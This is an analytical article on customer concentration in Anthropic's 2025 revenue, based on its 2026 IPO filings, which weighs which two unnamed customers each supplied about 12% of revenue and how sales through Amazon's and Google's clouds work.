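# Customer concentration in Anthropic's 2025 revenue

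## Anthropic's business and the documents that opened its accounts

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops and sells access to Claude, a family of AI models. Former researchers from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, led by Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now its president, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, and nearly a quarter came from two customers whose names are not public.

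Customer concentration is the share of a company's revenue that comes from its largest customers. Investors watch it because a concentrated company can lose much of its income at once if a single customer leaves or spends less. Nobody outside Anthropic and its backers could calculate this share until the autumn of 2026, when the company had to disclose its accounts to sell shares to the public for the first time (an initial public offering, or IPO).

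### What Anthropic sells, and to whom

Anthropic charges for Claude mainly by use. A customer's software sends requests to Claude through an interface called an API, and Anthropic counts the text sent and returned in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The bill is the number of tokens multiplied by a price, so it rises with the amount of work the customer gives Claude. An agent that reads through a large body of code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again can use thousands of times as many tokens as a short question. With a subscription, an individual or an employer instead pays a regular fee per user for access up to some limit.

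Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a report on the company's prospectus (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Much of the revenue also came from buyers who had made no long-term commitment.

Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, outlines the product line as Anthropic describes it to investors. The Claude Platform is a set of tools for companies that build their own applications on the models. Claude Code is an agent for programmers that plans, writes, tests and debugs software. It was released as a research preview in February 2025, so nearly all of its first year fell in 2025. Claude Cowork does similar multi-step work for office staff, opening files and moving between applications, but it was released in January 2026 and could not have contributed to 2025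 revenue. Claude.ai is the chat application that most individuals know, which Anthropic began merging with Cowork in September 2026.

Individuals mostly buy subscriptions. A few of them use so much that Anthropic counts these "prosumers" alongside organisations in its list of large customers.

Businesses also buy Claude for their own staff, and how much they spend depends heavily on what the staff do. Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, brings in less than $75 a month on average from each user who does not write code, Rijo notes. Ten thousand such users would bring in less than $9 million a year. Programmers who leave agents running can cost an employer far more per person.

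Software firms make up the remaining group of buyers, and they matter most for the question of concentration. Such a firm builds Claude into a product of its own, say a coding tool or a customer service bot, and sells that product under its own name. Anthropic's customer is then the firm. If a million people use the firm's product, Anthropic still has one customer, whose token bill covers the activity of all of them. A young software company with a popular product can in this way become a very large account within months. (Many buyers of every size reach Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which complicates the question of who the customer is.)

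### From confidential draft to stock exchange

A private company in the United States has no general duty to publish its accounts. Companies with publicly traded shares must file annual and quarterly reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but Anthropic had never filed one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Its customers disclosed little either, because supply contracts are usually confidential and even listed companies seldom break down their costs by supplier. Outsiders therefore relied on press estimates and whatever figures Anthropic chose to release when it raised money. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, published before the public prospectus, lists audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and customer concentration as information investors still lacked.

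The prospectus filled the gap. A company files one on the SEC's Form S-1 before it sells shares to the public. It may first submit a confidential draft, which it revises after SEC staff comment on it. The public sees nothing until the company files openly, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted such a draft. It gave no financial figures and described the step as giving it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review.

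The draft leaked nearly four months later. On 28 September Reuters published *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* by Echo Wang, who had seen the prospectus. Wang (2026) gave the first account of Anthropic's 2025 results: revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, operating expenses of $12.65 billion, and a net loss of about $42 billion. Roughly $34 billion of that loss was an accounting charge, not money spent on running the business. The report is also the source of the two-customer figure and of the warning that many of the largest clients had no long-term contract and could cut their spending or stop. Anthropic declined to comment.

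Wang's account of the leaked draft is open to question because other readers could not check it against the text. The figures are consistent with each other, though, since revenue of $4.6 billion less expenses of $12.65 billion leaves the operating loss of just over $8 billion that Wang reported. The draft put Anthropic's obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure at $518 billion, but that figure was out of date by early November, when the company was giving a total of $895.4 billion.

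Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The filing leaves the price and number of shares blank on its cover and carries the standard warnings that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". However, investors can sue over false statements in a registration statement once it has taken effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, called the filing the first detailed look at the company's finances, but noted that some of the information had already leaked through drafts and pitches to prospective investors. The new material was mostly about 2026, including first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025.

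The filing omitted third-quarter results, and some commentators accused the company of hiding them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought this unlikely because the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing, too short a time to prepare accounts to the standard of an S-1. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected the results in the next amendment. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed within the week, dated 2 November. It showed revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and $33.2 billion for the nine months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz had already quoted a leaked third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion from Bloomberg, which is close to the $16.9 billion left after subtracting first-half revenue from the nine-month total.

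More revisions followed, up to at least Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. The next day, the SEC declared the registration effective and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The sale closed on 20 November and raised about $93.5 billion before costs. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that it was the largest IPO on record.

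The figures in the following sections therefore come from different sources. The leaked draft first made public the 2025 total of about $4.6 billion and the share of it that came from two customers. The half-year figures come from the filing of 26 October, and the third-quarter figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the amendment of 2 November.

### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

In April 2026, before the leak, Anthropic (2026) put its "run-rate revenue" at approximately $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice the leaked figure of $4.6 billion. Both numbers can be right, because they measure different things.

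Recognised revenue, the figure that appears in the accounts, counts sales in the period when the company delivers the service. If a customer pays $1,200 on 1 December for a year's subscription, the company recognises $100 that year and $1,100 the next. Usage-based sales are simpler because Anthropic delivers the service when the model processes the tokens.

Run-rate revenue takes a recent short period and scales it up to a year. Accounting standards do not define it, so each company can choose its own recipe. Anthropic's became known through Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cited a person familiar with the matter and whom the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. As Willison (2026) gives it, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two:

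run rate = 13 × (usage sales, last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscriptions)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, or about a year. For example, with invented numbers, a company with $550 million of usage sales in the last four weeks and $150 million a month in subscriptions would have a run rate of $7.15 billion (13 × $550 million) plus $1.8 billion (12 × $150 million), or just under $9 billion. Its actual revenue over the past twelve months could be very different, because a run rate assumes that the latest month's sales continue for a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* describes a run rate as an annualised snapshot, distinct from audited annual revenue.

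The accounts make it possible to compare Anthropic's recognised revenue with its run rates over 2025. The public filings give recognised revenue for the first half of the year ($1.16 billion) and the third quarter ($1.4 billion). Subtracting both from the leaked annual total leaves about $2 billion for the fourth quarter. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* collects the run rates the company announced during the year.

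| Part of 2025 | Recognised revenue | The same pace over a full year | Run rate that Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $1.16 billion | $2.3 billion | about $1 billion at the start of the year |
| July to September | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | over $5 billion (announced 2 September) |
| October to December | about $2 billion | about $8 billion | about $9 billion at the end of the year |

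Anthropic earned only a quarter of its 2025 revenue in the first half of the year. Its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion in January to $9 billion by December. It had been selling at the December rate for a few weeks at most, so its revenue for the full year was well below $9 billion.

The table also bears on an earlier dispute over whether Anthropic's stated run rates were reliable. When they were the only figures available, some people dismissed them because they came from the company, and the technology writer Ed Zitron was openly sceptical of the $30 billion that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Willison (2026) replied that the figures appeared in fundraising announcements, that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and that the S-1 would reveal the real numbers anyway. At least for 2025, the later figures support Willison, since recognised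 revenue in the last two quarters is about what the run rates implied. This agreement also makes the leaked annual total more credible, because a total much above or below $4.6 billion would have meant fourth-quarter revenue that did not match the December run rate.

A run rate can be calculated correctly and still mislead, because it multiplies the latest month's revenue by 12, including any unusual spending. Willison cites an anonymously sourced Axios item in which a consultant described a client that spent $500 million in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. That month's spending would add $6 billion to the run rate, more than Anthropic's recognised revenue for all of 2025.

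The gap between run rate and recognised revenue narrows when growth slows. Anthropic reportedly told investors that its run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Recognised revenue for the third quarter, multiplied by four, is only slightly higher, at about $68 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported slower growth in that quarter. Growth had not yet slowed in this way in 2025, so the choice of denominator makes a real difference to a customer's share. The two-customer share is based on the $4.6 billion that Anthropic recognised over the whole of 2025, so it averages over a year in which the company grew about ninefold between January and December.

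## What the prospectus says about two large customers

Wang reported in a single sentence that the two customers accounted for "nearly a quarter" of revenue. The next day, Dina (2026) pointed out in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Reuters had not named them. It was unclear whether Reuters was withholding the names or had never seen them.

*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites the confidential filing obtained by Reuters and reports that two unnamed customers each contributed 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives the same figures and adds that the prospectus does not identify either customer.

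All three accounts go back to one leaked document, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Their figures are consistent, though, since two customers at 12% each make 24%, or "nearly a quarter". Companies also often disclose large customers this way, with a whole-number percentage for each.

*Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the draft to June 2026 and notes that the Financial Times published details from it on the same evening as Reuters. The draft's age matters little for the customers' shares of revenue, because 2025 had already ended.

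### The accounting rule behind the figure

Anthropic had to disclose this information because American accounting standards require companies selling shares to the public to report how much they rely on their major customers. The rule is paragraph 280-10-50-42 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's Accounting Standards Codification.

To apply the rule, a company counts all businesses that it knows to be under common control as one customer, so it adds a parent's purchases to those of its subsidiaries. Microsoft owns the code-hosting company GitHub, for example, so anything the two bought from Anthropic would go into one total. Two sister companies that each spent $250 million on Claude in 2025 would be a single customer of $500 million. Two start-ups with the same venture capital investor count separately unless the investor controls both. A national government counts as one customer,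 however many of its agencies buy.

The company then compares each customer's total with 10% of its own revenue for the year. For Anthropic in 2025, that threshold was about $458 million. For every customer at or above it, the company must disclose that the customer exists, how much revenue came from it, and which business segment recorded the sales. Many companies give the amount only as a percentage of revenue.

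Under the standard, the company "need not disclose the identity of a major customer", so financial statements often list "Customer A" and "Customer B". The customers may also prefer to be anonymous. If a software firm that builds its product on Claude were named next to a 12% share, its competitors could work out roughly what it pays for its most important supply.

### Whether securities law requires the names

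Some people expected the prospectus to name the customers anyway. *Anthropic's S-1*, a preview from Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, lists customer concentration among the facts that only the filing would reveal. It adds that Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must tell investors outside the financial statements, requires companies to name customers that account for more than 10% of revenue.

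This version of the rule is outdated. Item 101 of the regulation used to require a company to name a customer that brought in 10% or more of its revenue, but only if losing that customer would materially harm the business. In August 2020 the SEC removed the 10% threshold and the express duty to name customers, effective that November. A company must now describe its dependence on certain customers where this is material to understanding the business.

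A company may still have to disclose a customer's name for other reasons. It must file as an exhibit any contract on which its business substantially depends, and the regulation's example is a contract to sell the major part of its products. A customer that buys 12% is well short of that. SEC staff may also ask for more detail when they comment on a draft, and a company must not omit a fact if that would make the rest of its account misleading. None of this automatically requires a company to name a customer that reaches 10%, so the missing names don't suggest that Anthropic broke a rule.

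### The share in dollars

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion in its profile *Anthropic*. Each customer's 12 per cent share of that is $550 million, or $1.1 billion for the two together. 程 calculates $552 million each from the rounded total of $4.6 billion.

Rounding the percentages makes a bigger difference. A reported 12% could be anything from 11.5% to 12.5%, or $527 million to $573 million, so one customer could have spent $40 million more than the other and still had the same rounded percentage.

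*Anthropic招股书里最值得看的14个细节* (龙, 2026) reports from the public filing that Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024. Each of the two customers spent more than that in 2025, when revenue rose by about $4.2 billion. If the two bought nothing in 2024, they supplied $1.1 billion of the increase, or 26%. If they accounted for all of 2024 revenue, they supplied about $714 million, or 17%. At least about three-quarters of the growth therefore came from other customers.

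金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site, divides the year's revenue into about $3.8 billion from usage and $789 million from subscriptions. The two customers spent more than Anthropic's entire subscription income, so at least $300 million of their spending was for usage. Very likely nearly all of it was, because a customer would need an enormous workforce to spend half a billion dollars on per-user fees. If so, the two supplied about 29% of usage revenue, which is higher than their share of total revenue.

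The press accounts give large-customer shares only for 2025, although the rule applies separately to each year in the accounts. In 2023, when Anthropic's revenue was $41 million, a customer needed to spend only about $4 million to cross the threshold, and in 2024 about $39 million. A company that small could easily have had several such customers, but without their shares nobody can tell whether the 24% in 2025 was a rise or a fall from earlier years. The later direction is clearer, because Sacra notes that no customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026.

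### What the figure leaves open

An annual share doesn't show when in the year a customer spent its money, which matters for a company growing as fast as Anthropic was in 2025. The table uses the quarterly revenue figures from 龙 and shows three invented customers who each spend $550 million over the year.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $376 million | $787 million | $1,382 million | $2,040 million |
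| Share of a customer that grows in step with Anthropic | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Share of a customer that spends the same every quarter | 37% | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| Share of a customer that starts in July and then spends evenly | 0% | 0% | 20% | 13% |

The accounts would show all three customers at 12% of revenue, but Anthropic would enter 2026 about half as dependent on the customer with flat spending as on either of the others.

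One earlier report suggests that the real customers' share of revenue was shrinking. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed about $4 billion around the middle of 2025. About $1.2 billion of that, or 30%, came from its two largest customers, according to an article that 程 cites from The Information, a technology news site. If they were the same two customers, and if they also made up 30% of sales in the first half, they spent about $350 million by the end of June. The remaining $750 million would be 22% of second-half revenue. This calculation is rough because it mixes a press estimate of annualised revenue with recognised revenue.

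The prospectus's breakdown of unpaid bills does not show how much the two large customers owed. That figure might have given a better idea of the timing of their purchases, because bills outstanding in December come mostly from recent sales. Companies often list the customers that owe a large part of the total, but the prospectus divides the debt by who collects it. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. A bill that Amazon collects may be owed by any company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud.

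The two customers may also differ in how much profit they bring in. Suppose that one pays list prices and costs Anthropic 40 cents in computing for each dollar it spends, while the other has negotiated a discount and costs 70 cents. On $550 million of sales to each, Anthropic would have $330 million left from the first and $165 million from the second, so losing the first would reduce profit by twice as much. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. Anthropic's overall computing costs don't show how profitable each customer is. They were about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, but that includes the cost of developing new models, which no single customer causes.

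Reports conflict on whether the two customers had long-term contracts. 龙 puts the 12% shares under a heading that says neither customer had one. 程 writes that many large customers other than these two had none, which would suggest that the two did. Wang writes only that "many of its largest clients" were free to cut or stop their spending, which supports neither reading. The two biggest customers might well be among them, but Anthropic also had the most reason to negotiate commitments from those two.

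The figure sets only an upper limit on the third-largest customer's spending, which was less than $458 million if just two customers reached the threshold. The other 76% of revenue, about $3.5 billion, might have come from thousands of small accounts, or it might have included three more customers at 9% each, in which case five companies supplied just over half of Anthropic's revenue.

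## Which companies the two customers may be

No filing names the two customers, and no news organisation has confirmed who they are. Every name suggested so far is inferred from older reporting on Anthropic's largest accounts or from what particular companies spend on Claude.

Most guesses are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two tools for programmers. Cursor is a code editor from Anysphere, a start-up founded in 2022 that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Journalists and investors linked both tools to Anthropic's revenue in the summer of 2025, more than a year before the prospectus leaked. A different pair, Microsoft and Meta, was first suggested in October 2026.

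### The August 2025 report

On 8 August 2025 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that Cursor and GitHub Copilot brought in about $1.2 billion of the $4 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic had reached earlier that year. It cited "sources familiar with the matter".

The figure probably came from The Information. 程 attributes the same $1.2 billion and $4 billion to that site, and VentureBeat's article, as copied on Longterm Wiki, links to a report there on Anthropic's revenue. According to 程, nobody had confirmed who the customers were, but some investors guessed Cursor and GitHub Copilot. VentureBeat named the two companies without saying they were unconfirmed. It may have checked the names with a source close to Anthropic, whom it cites for a growth figure, or it may have reported a guess as fact.

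VentureBeat wrote that the two customers accounted for "nearly a quarter" of Anthropic's income, the same words Reuters used a year later about the whole of 2025. The match is partly a coincidence, because VentureBeat compared the $1.2 billion with a newer run rate of $5 billion, which gives 24%. The share was 30% of the corresponding run rate of $4 billion.

Other estimates from the same week are a little higher. *Anthropic's Platform Dilemma* (Cuofano, 2025) puts the revenue from Cursor and GitHub Copilot at $1.4 billion. According to a short summary of *Anthropics new Claude 4.1 dominates coding tests days before GPT-5 arrives* (Nuez, 2025), two unnamed customers supplied nearly half of $3.1 billion in API revenue, which is about the same amount.

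According to VentureBeat's figures, Anthropic's revenue from businesses grew seventeenfold in the year to June 2025, while its business without the two largest customers grew a little over elevenfold. The two figures may not cover quite the same sales, but the gap suggests that the two customers' spending on Anthropic grew faster than everyone else's and was small a year earlier. Both coding tools fit that pattern, since Copilot did not offer Claude in June 2024 and Cursor was still a very small company.

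### How each product uses Claude

When a programmer asks Cursor to fix a bug, for example, Cursor adds the relevant parts of the code to the request and sends it to a model through the model maker's API. The model returns an explanation or changes to the code. If the task takes many steps, Cursor calls the model again at each one, often with much of the same code attached. The programmer pays Cursor, which pays Anthropic.

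Cursor already offered Claude before 2025. On 1 July 2025, The Information reported that Cursor depended on Anthropic's models and was one of Anthropic's biggest customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. Claude Sonnet 4 was Cursor's default model until August, according to Sacra's *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, so requests from users who never changed the setting went to Anthropic.

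程 reports that Cursor also said in 2025 that its higher-priced subscription depended on multi-year partnerships with Anthropic and other model makers. If Cursor is one of the two customers, this favours reading the prospectus to mean that those two had long-term contracts and many other large customers did not. However, a partnership may not include a minimum spend.

GitHub Copilot works in a similar way, mostly as an add-on to other code editors. Subscribers or their employers pay GitHub per user, and GitHub pays for the models. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models until late 2024, when GitHub added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and opened it to all Copilot users. OpenAI's models still supplied the suggestions that appear as a programmer types. They also remained the default in Copilot's chat for most of 2025, so programmers who wanted Claude had to pick it from a menu. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion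 in OpenAI, as VentureBeat points out, which gave it a reason to favour OpenAI's models over Anthropic's.

Neither company is known to have published how much of its usage went to Claude. The nearest substitute is the investment firm Menlo Ventures' survey of 150 technical leaders at large companies, which VentureBeat cites. It put Anthropic's share of the code generation market at 42% and OpenAI's at 21%. Claude's share was probably higher than 42% in Cursor, where it was the default, and lower in Copilot. Claude was expensive, so its share of the two products' spending would be higher than its share of their requests. VentureBeat put the price of Claude Opus 4 at about seven times that of GPT-5 for certain tasks.

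### Whether Cursor could have paid $550 million

Each of the two customers spent about $550 million in 2025, a very large sum for a company of Cursor's size. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, has not published its accounts, but its annualised revenue on several dates is available from Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an earlier Sacra update, the investment newsletter Finimize and TechBriefly (2026), which relays Bloomberg.

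| Date | Cursor's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million |
| February 2025 | $100 million |
| April 2025 | $200 million |
| May 2025 | $500 million |
| November 2025 | about $1 billion |
| Early March 2026 | above $2 billion |

Drawing straight lines between these points and adding up the months puts Cursor's 2025 revenue at about $570 million. The true figure could be tens of millions of dollars higher or lower because the reports seldom give exact dates. To account for 12% of Anthropic's revenue after rounding, Cursor would have had to spend at least $527 million on Claude, more than 90% of its own revenue. If Cursor had spent all its revenue on models and 42% of that had gone to Anthropic, as in the Menlo survey, it would have paid Anthropic about $240 million, or 5% of Anthropic's revenue.

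A start-up can spend that much of its revenue on a single supplier if investors cover its other costs, and Cursor's pricing made this quite possible. Until June 2025, its $20 monthly plan included 500 fast requests. Cursor then switched to a plan in which $20 bought use at API rates, enough for roughly 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to a company profile on the jobs site Simplify. That is about 9 cents a request. At that rate, a subscriber who used all 500 requests on Claude under the old plan would have cost Cursor about $44 a month while paying $20. Even under the new plan, Cursor kept almost nothing from a subscriber who spent the whole allowance on Claude, unless Anthropic gave it a discount.

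Cursor had little trouble raising money to cover such losses. According to Quartz (2026), its valuation rose from $2.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $29.3 billion in November, when it closed a $2.3 billion funding round. That round came too late to pay for most of the year's tokens, so earlier investors must have covered any shortfall until then.

The main difficulty is that Cursor also had to pay for other companies' models. It sold access to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and by the start of 2026 it was one of OpenAI's five largest customers by revenue, according to a Wired report cited by Simplify. Some subscribers also did not use their full allowance. If Cursor did pay Anthropic $527 million or more, it probably spent more on models than it earned in revenue. That is possible, but it is near the most Cursor could plausibly have spent.

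### GitHub Copilot and the rest of Microsoft

Copilot's own revenue raises the same doubt. Sacra puts it at $400 million a year in November 2024. If it doubled over the following year, Copilot would have taken in about $600 million during 2025. A Claude bill of $550 million would have used up more than 90% of that, even though Copilot sent much of its work to OpenAI's models.

The August 2025 figure is also hard to reconcile with the two products' revenue. In mid-2025 Cursor had annualised revenue of about $500 million, and the latest figure for Copilot, from the previous November, was $400 million. Together they would have been paying Anthropic $1.2 billion a year from revenue of roughly $900 million, plus any growth at Copilot since November. Either Copilot had grown very quickly, or both products were losing money on Claude, or the $1.2 billion included something else.

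Microsoft could afford the losses, and it may also have bought Claude for other purposes. It began offering Claude in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in September 2025. Under the common-control rule, all of Microsoft would be one customer in Anthropic's accounts. Clients who buy Claude through Microsoft's cloud are separate customers.

Microsoft's own programmers accounted for very little of its spending on Claude in 2025. Microsoft gave Claude Code to several thousand engineers that December, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, according to 新智元's *Claude太贵了！微软砍掉超三成预算，Meta用户直接腰斩* (2026). At the top of that range, Claude Code for 5,000 engineers would have cost $10 million that month. If Microsoft spent $550 million on Claude in 2025, nearly all of it must have gone on products it sold to others, and GitHub Copilot was the only one of those products that had offered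 Claude all year.

### Whether the mid-year pace fits the full year

An annualised $1.2 billion is $100 million a month. The two customers averaged about $125 million a month in the second half, based on the rough split of $350 million by the end of June and $750 million afterwards.

So the figures are compatible. The two customers would have raised their combined spending by about a quarter after the middle of the year, while Anthropic's total sales rose by about 70%. An annual pace of $4 billion by the end of June is also believable, because Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $787 million averaged $3.1 billion a year and the company was growing fast.

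Cuofano's $1.4 billion also fits, but it implies that the two customers' spending stopped growing in the summer. If they made up 35% of first-half sales, they would have spent about $405 million by June and $695 million afterwards. The second amount is about $116 million a month, almost exactly their mid-year pace. Cursor's revenue doubled between May and November, so it would have been paying Anthropic a shrinking share of that revenue. This is plausible, since Cursor changed its default model in August.

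This evidence supports the view that the two largest customers in mid-2025 were still the two largest over the whole year. It does little to identify them, because any two companies spending $100 million a month in June would fit it equally well.

### Microsoft and Meta

In October 2026 The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* described Meta and Microsoft as among Anthropic's biggest corporate customers. The article appeared a week after the prospectus leaked, and Chinese outlets soon connected the two stories. 鲍, in *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖*, writes that Meta and Microsoft are very probably the two customers, or that one of them is. 新智元 calls this the general guess in the market.

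The sums reported for Microsoft and Meta are large enough for either to be one of the two customers, but they are from 2026, and the 12% shares are of 2025 revenue. Microsoft had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Claude for its own staff. Meta spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, or about $1.4 billion a year, even after the number of its employees using the tool had fallen from 60,000 to 30,000.

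Claude Code was much smaller in 2025. VentureBeat put its annualised revenue at nearly $400 million that August, or about $31 million every 28 days from all customers. Meta alone was paying more than three times that in the autumn of 2026. To reach $550 million in 2025, Meta would have had to buy most of its Claude through the API or spend well over $100 million a month from September onwards, and no report describes either. Meta also had no widely sold product running on Claude that would have added to its staff's use.

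Microsoft is a strong candidate anyway, because of GitHub. The October reporting therefore gives little reason to replace Cursor with Meta.

### Amazon, Google and smaller software firms

Amazon is the most plausible candidate that no source has named as one of the two largest customers. In 2025 it released Alexa+, a voice assistant, and Kiro, a coding tool, and used Claude in both. It could easily have paid $550 million, and a new product with millions of users would also explain why a customer grew so fast. However, no figure is available for Amazon's own purchases.

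Many companies buy Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which is another reason people might suspect that Amazon and Google are the two customers. These resold purchases made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 程, who notes that the buyers were the clouds' clients, not Amazon or Google themselves. The two customers can't simply be the two clouds, because their shares add up to 24%. If Anthropic had counted each cloud as the customer for everything sold through it, the shares would add up to nearly 47%.

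Google is a weak candidate as a buyer for its own use, because it develops the competing Gemini models and has good reason to run its products and its programmers' tools on them.

Smaller coding firms are mostly too small to be one of the two customers. JetBrains, a long-established maker of programming tools that also used Claude, had revenue of $593 million in 2024, according to Sacra. To be one of the two, it would have had to pay Anthropic nearly all of that, although most of its income came from products that existed long before Claude. The other software firms that VentureBeat mentions as customers or admirers of Claude, such as Windsurf, Harvey and Base44, were younger and even smaller.

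Large employers and business software companies do not reach the threshold either. Sacra's profile of Anthropic mentions a multi-year, $200 million deal with the data company Snowflake, well below the one-year threshold of $458 million. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Each user who doesn't write code costs less than $75 a month, so Deloitte would have paid at most about $423 million even if all 470,000 had used Claude for the whole of 2025.

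One of the two customers may be a company that has not been publicly identified as a buyer. VentureBeat reported that by August 2025 Anthropic had signed three times as many eight- or nine-figure contracts as in all of 2024. Most of the customers behind those contracts have never been publicly named.

### The ranking and what would settle it

The evidence is strongest for Cursor. The Information listed it among Anthropic's biggest customers in July 2025, VentureBeat named it as one of the two a month later, and Claude was its default model for much of the year. The reason for doubt is that Cursor would have had to spend almost all its revenue on Claude.

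Microsoft is the second most likely candidate, close behind the first. It clearly could have afforded the spending, but fewer reports from 2025 point to it, and the case depends on how often Copilot's users chose Claude over the default model. Amazon is a distant third, based only on its size and products. Meta is fourth because the evidence for it, though good, concerns a year other than 2025. Google and the smaller software firms are the least likely.

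Cursor and Microsoft are therefore the most likely pair, though it would not be very surprising if one of them were wrong. Both names come from the same few sources, and the most specific account may have started as a guess by investors.

Anthropic could name the two customers, but its first annual report, due in 2027, may repeat the 2025 percentages without names. The company's correspondence with the SEC about its share offering might identify them if SEC staff asked about them. The SEC publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. A company can ask the SEC to keep parts of its replies confidential.

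The customers' own accounts are less promising. Microsoft is so large that $550 million would not stand out among its costs. Cursor's accounts would be far more useful, because a bill of that size would be by far its largest expense, but they may never become public. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) observed that the timing of the purchase let SpaceX leave details about Cursor out of its prospectus. A listed buyer must file the accounts of a company it acquires only if the deal is large enough by one of several measures, with the lowest threshold at 20%. The $60 billion purchase is about 3% of SpaceX's value, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts at around $2 trillion. The names may be most likely to come out through a leaked invoice or contract, or through a lawsuit that brought one into court.

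## Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to sell Claude, which is separate from its reliance on two large customers. The three companies rent out computing power over the internet, and each runs a cloud marketplace where its clients can buy other companies' software, including Claude. According to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026), the public filing confirms that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, and that the two large customers accounted for 24%.

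The 47% is the share of revenue from sales through the two clouds, and the 24% is the share from the two largest customers. The same sale can count towards both, and no source gives the overlap. If the two largest customers bought everything directly from Anthropic, 71% of revenue came either from them or through the two clouds. If they bought everything through the clouds, the figure is 47%.

### How one dollar reaches Anthropic

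An insurance company that already rents servers from Amazon and wants Claude to summarise claims can turn Claude on in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and accept Anthropic's terms inside its existing Amazon account. This is appealing because the insurer does not have to open a new account or set up a new way to pay. Anthropic says more than 100,000 customers use Claude through Bedrock.

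Say the insurer then uses a dollar's worth of tokens. Amazon adds the dollar to the insurer's cloud bill, collects it, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. The fee averaged about 16 cents in 2025, so Anthropic would receive about 84 cents. Anthropic records the full dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as an expense under "sales, marketing and partnerships". If Amazon hasn't yet passed the money on when the year ends, Anthropic also lists it among its unpaid customer bills.

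Anthropic also pays the same cloud companies for much of the computing that runs Claude. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) points out that they therefore earn from Claude twice, by supplying computing and by collecting the marketplace fee.

### Why the end buyer counts as the customer

Under American accounting standards, a company that controls a product or service before the buyer receives it is a principal, and records the full price as revenue. A company that only arranges the sale for someone else is an agent, and records just its commission. To decide which role a company has, accountants look at who is responsible for delivery, who sets the price, and who bears the loss if something goes unsold.

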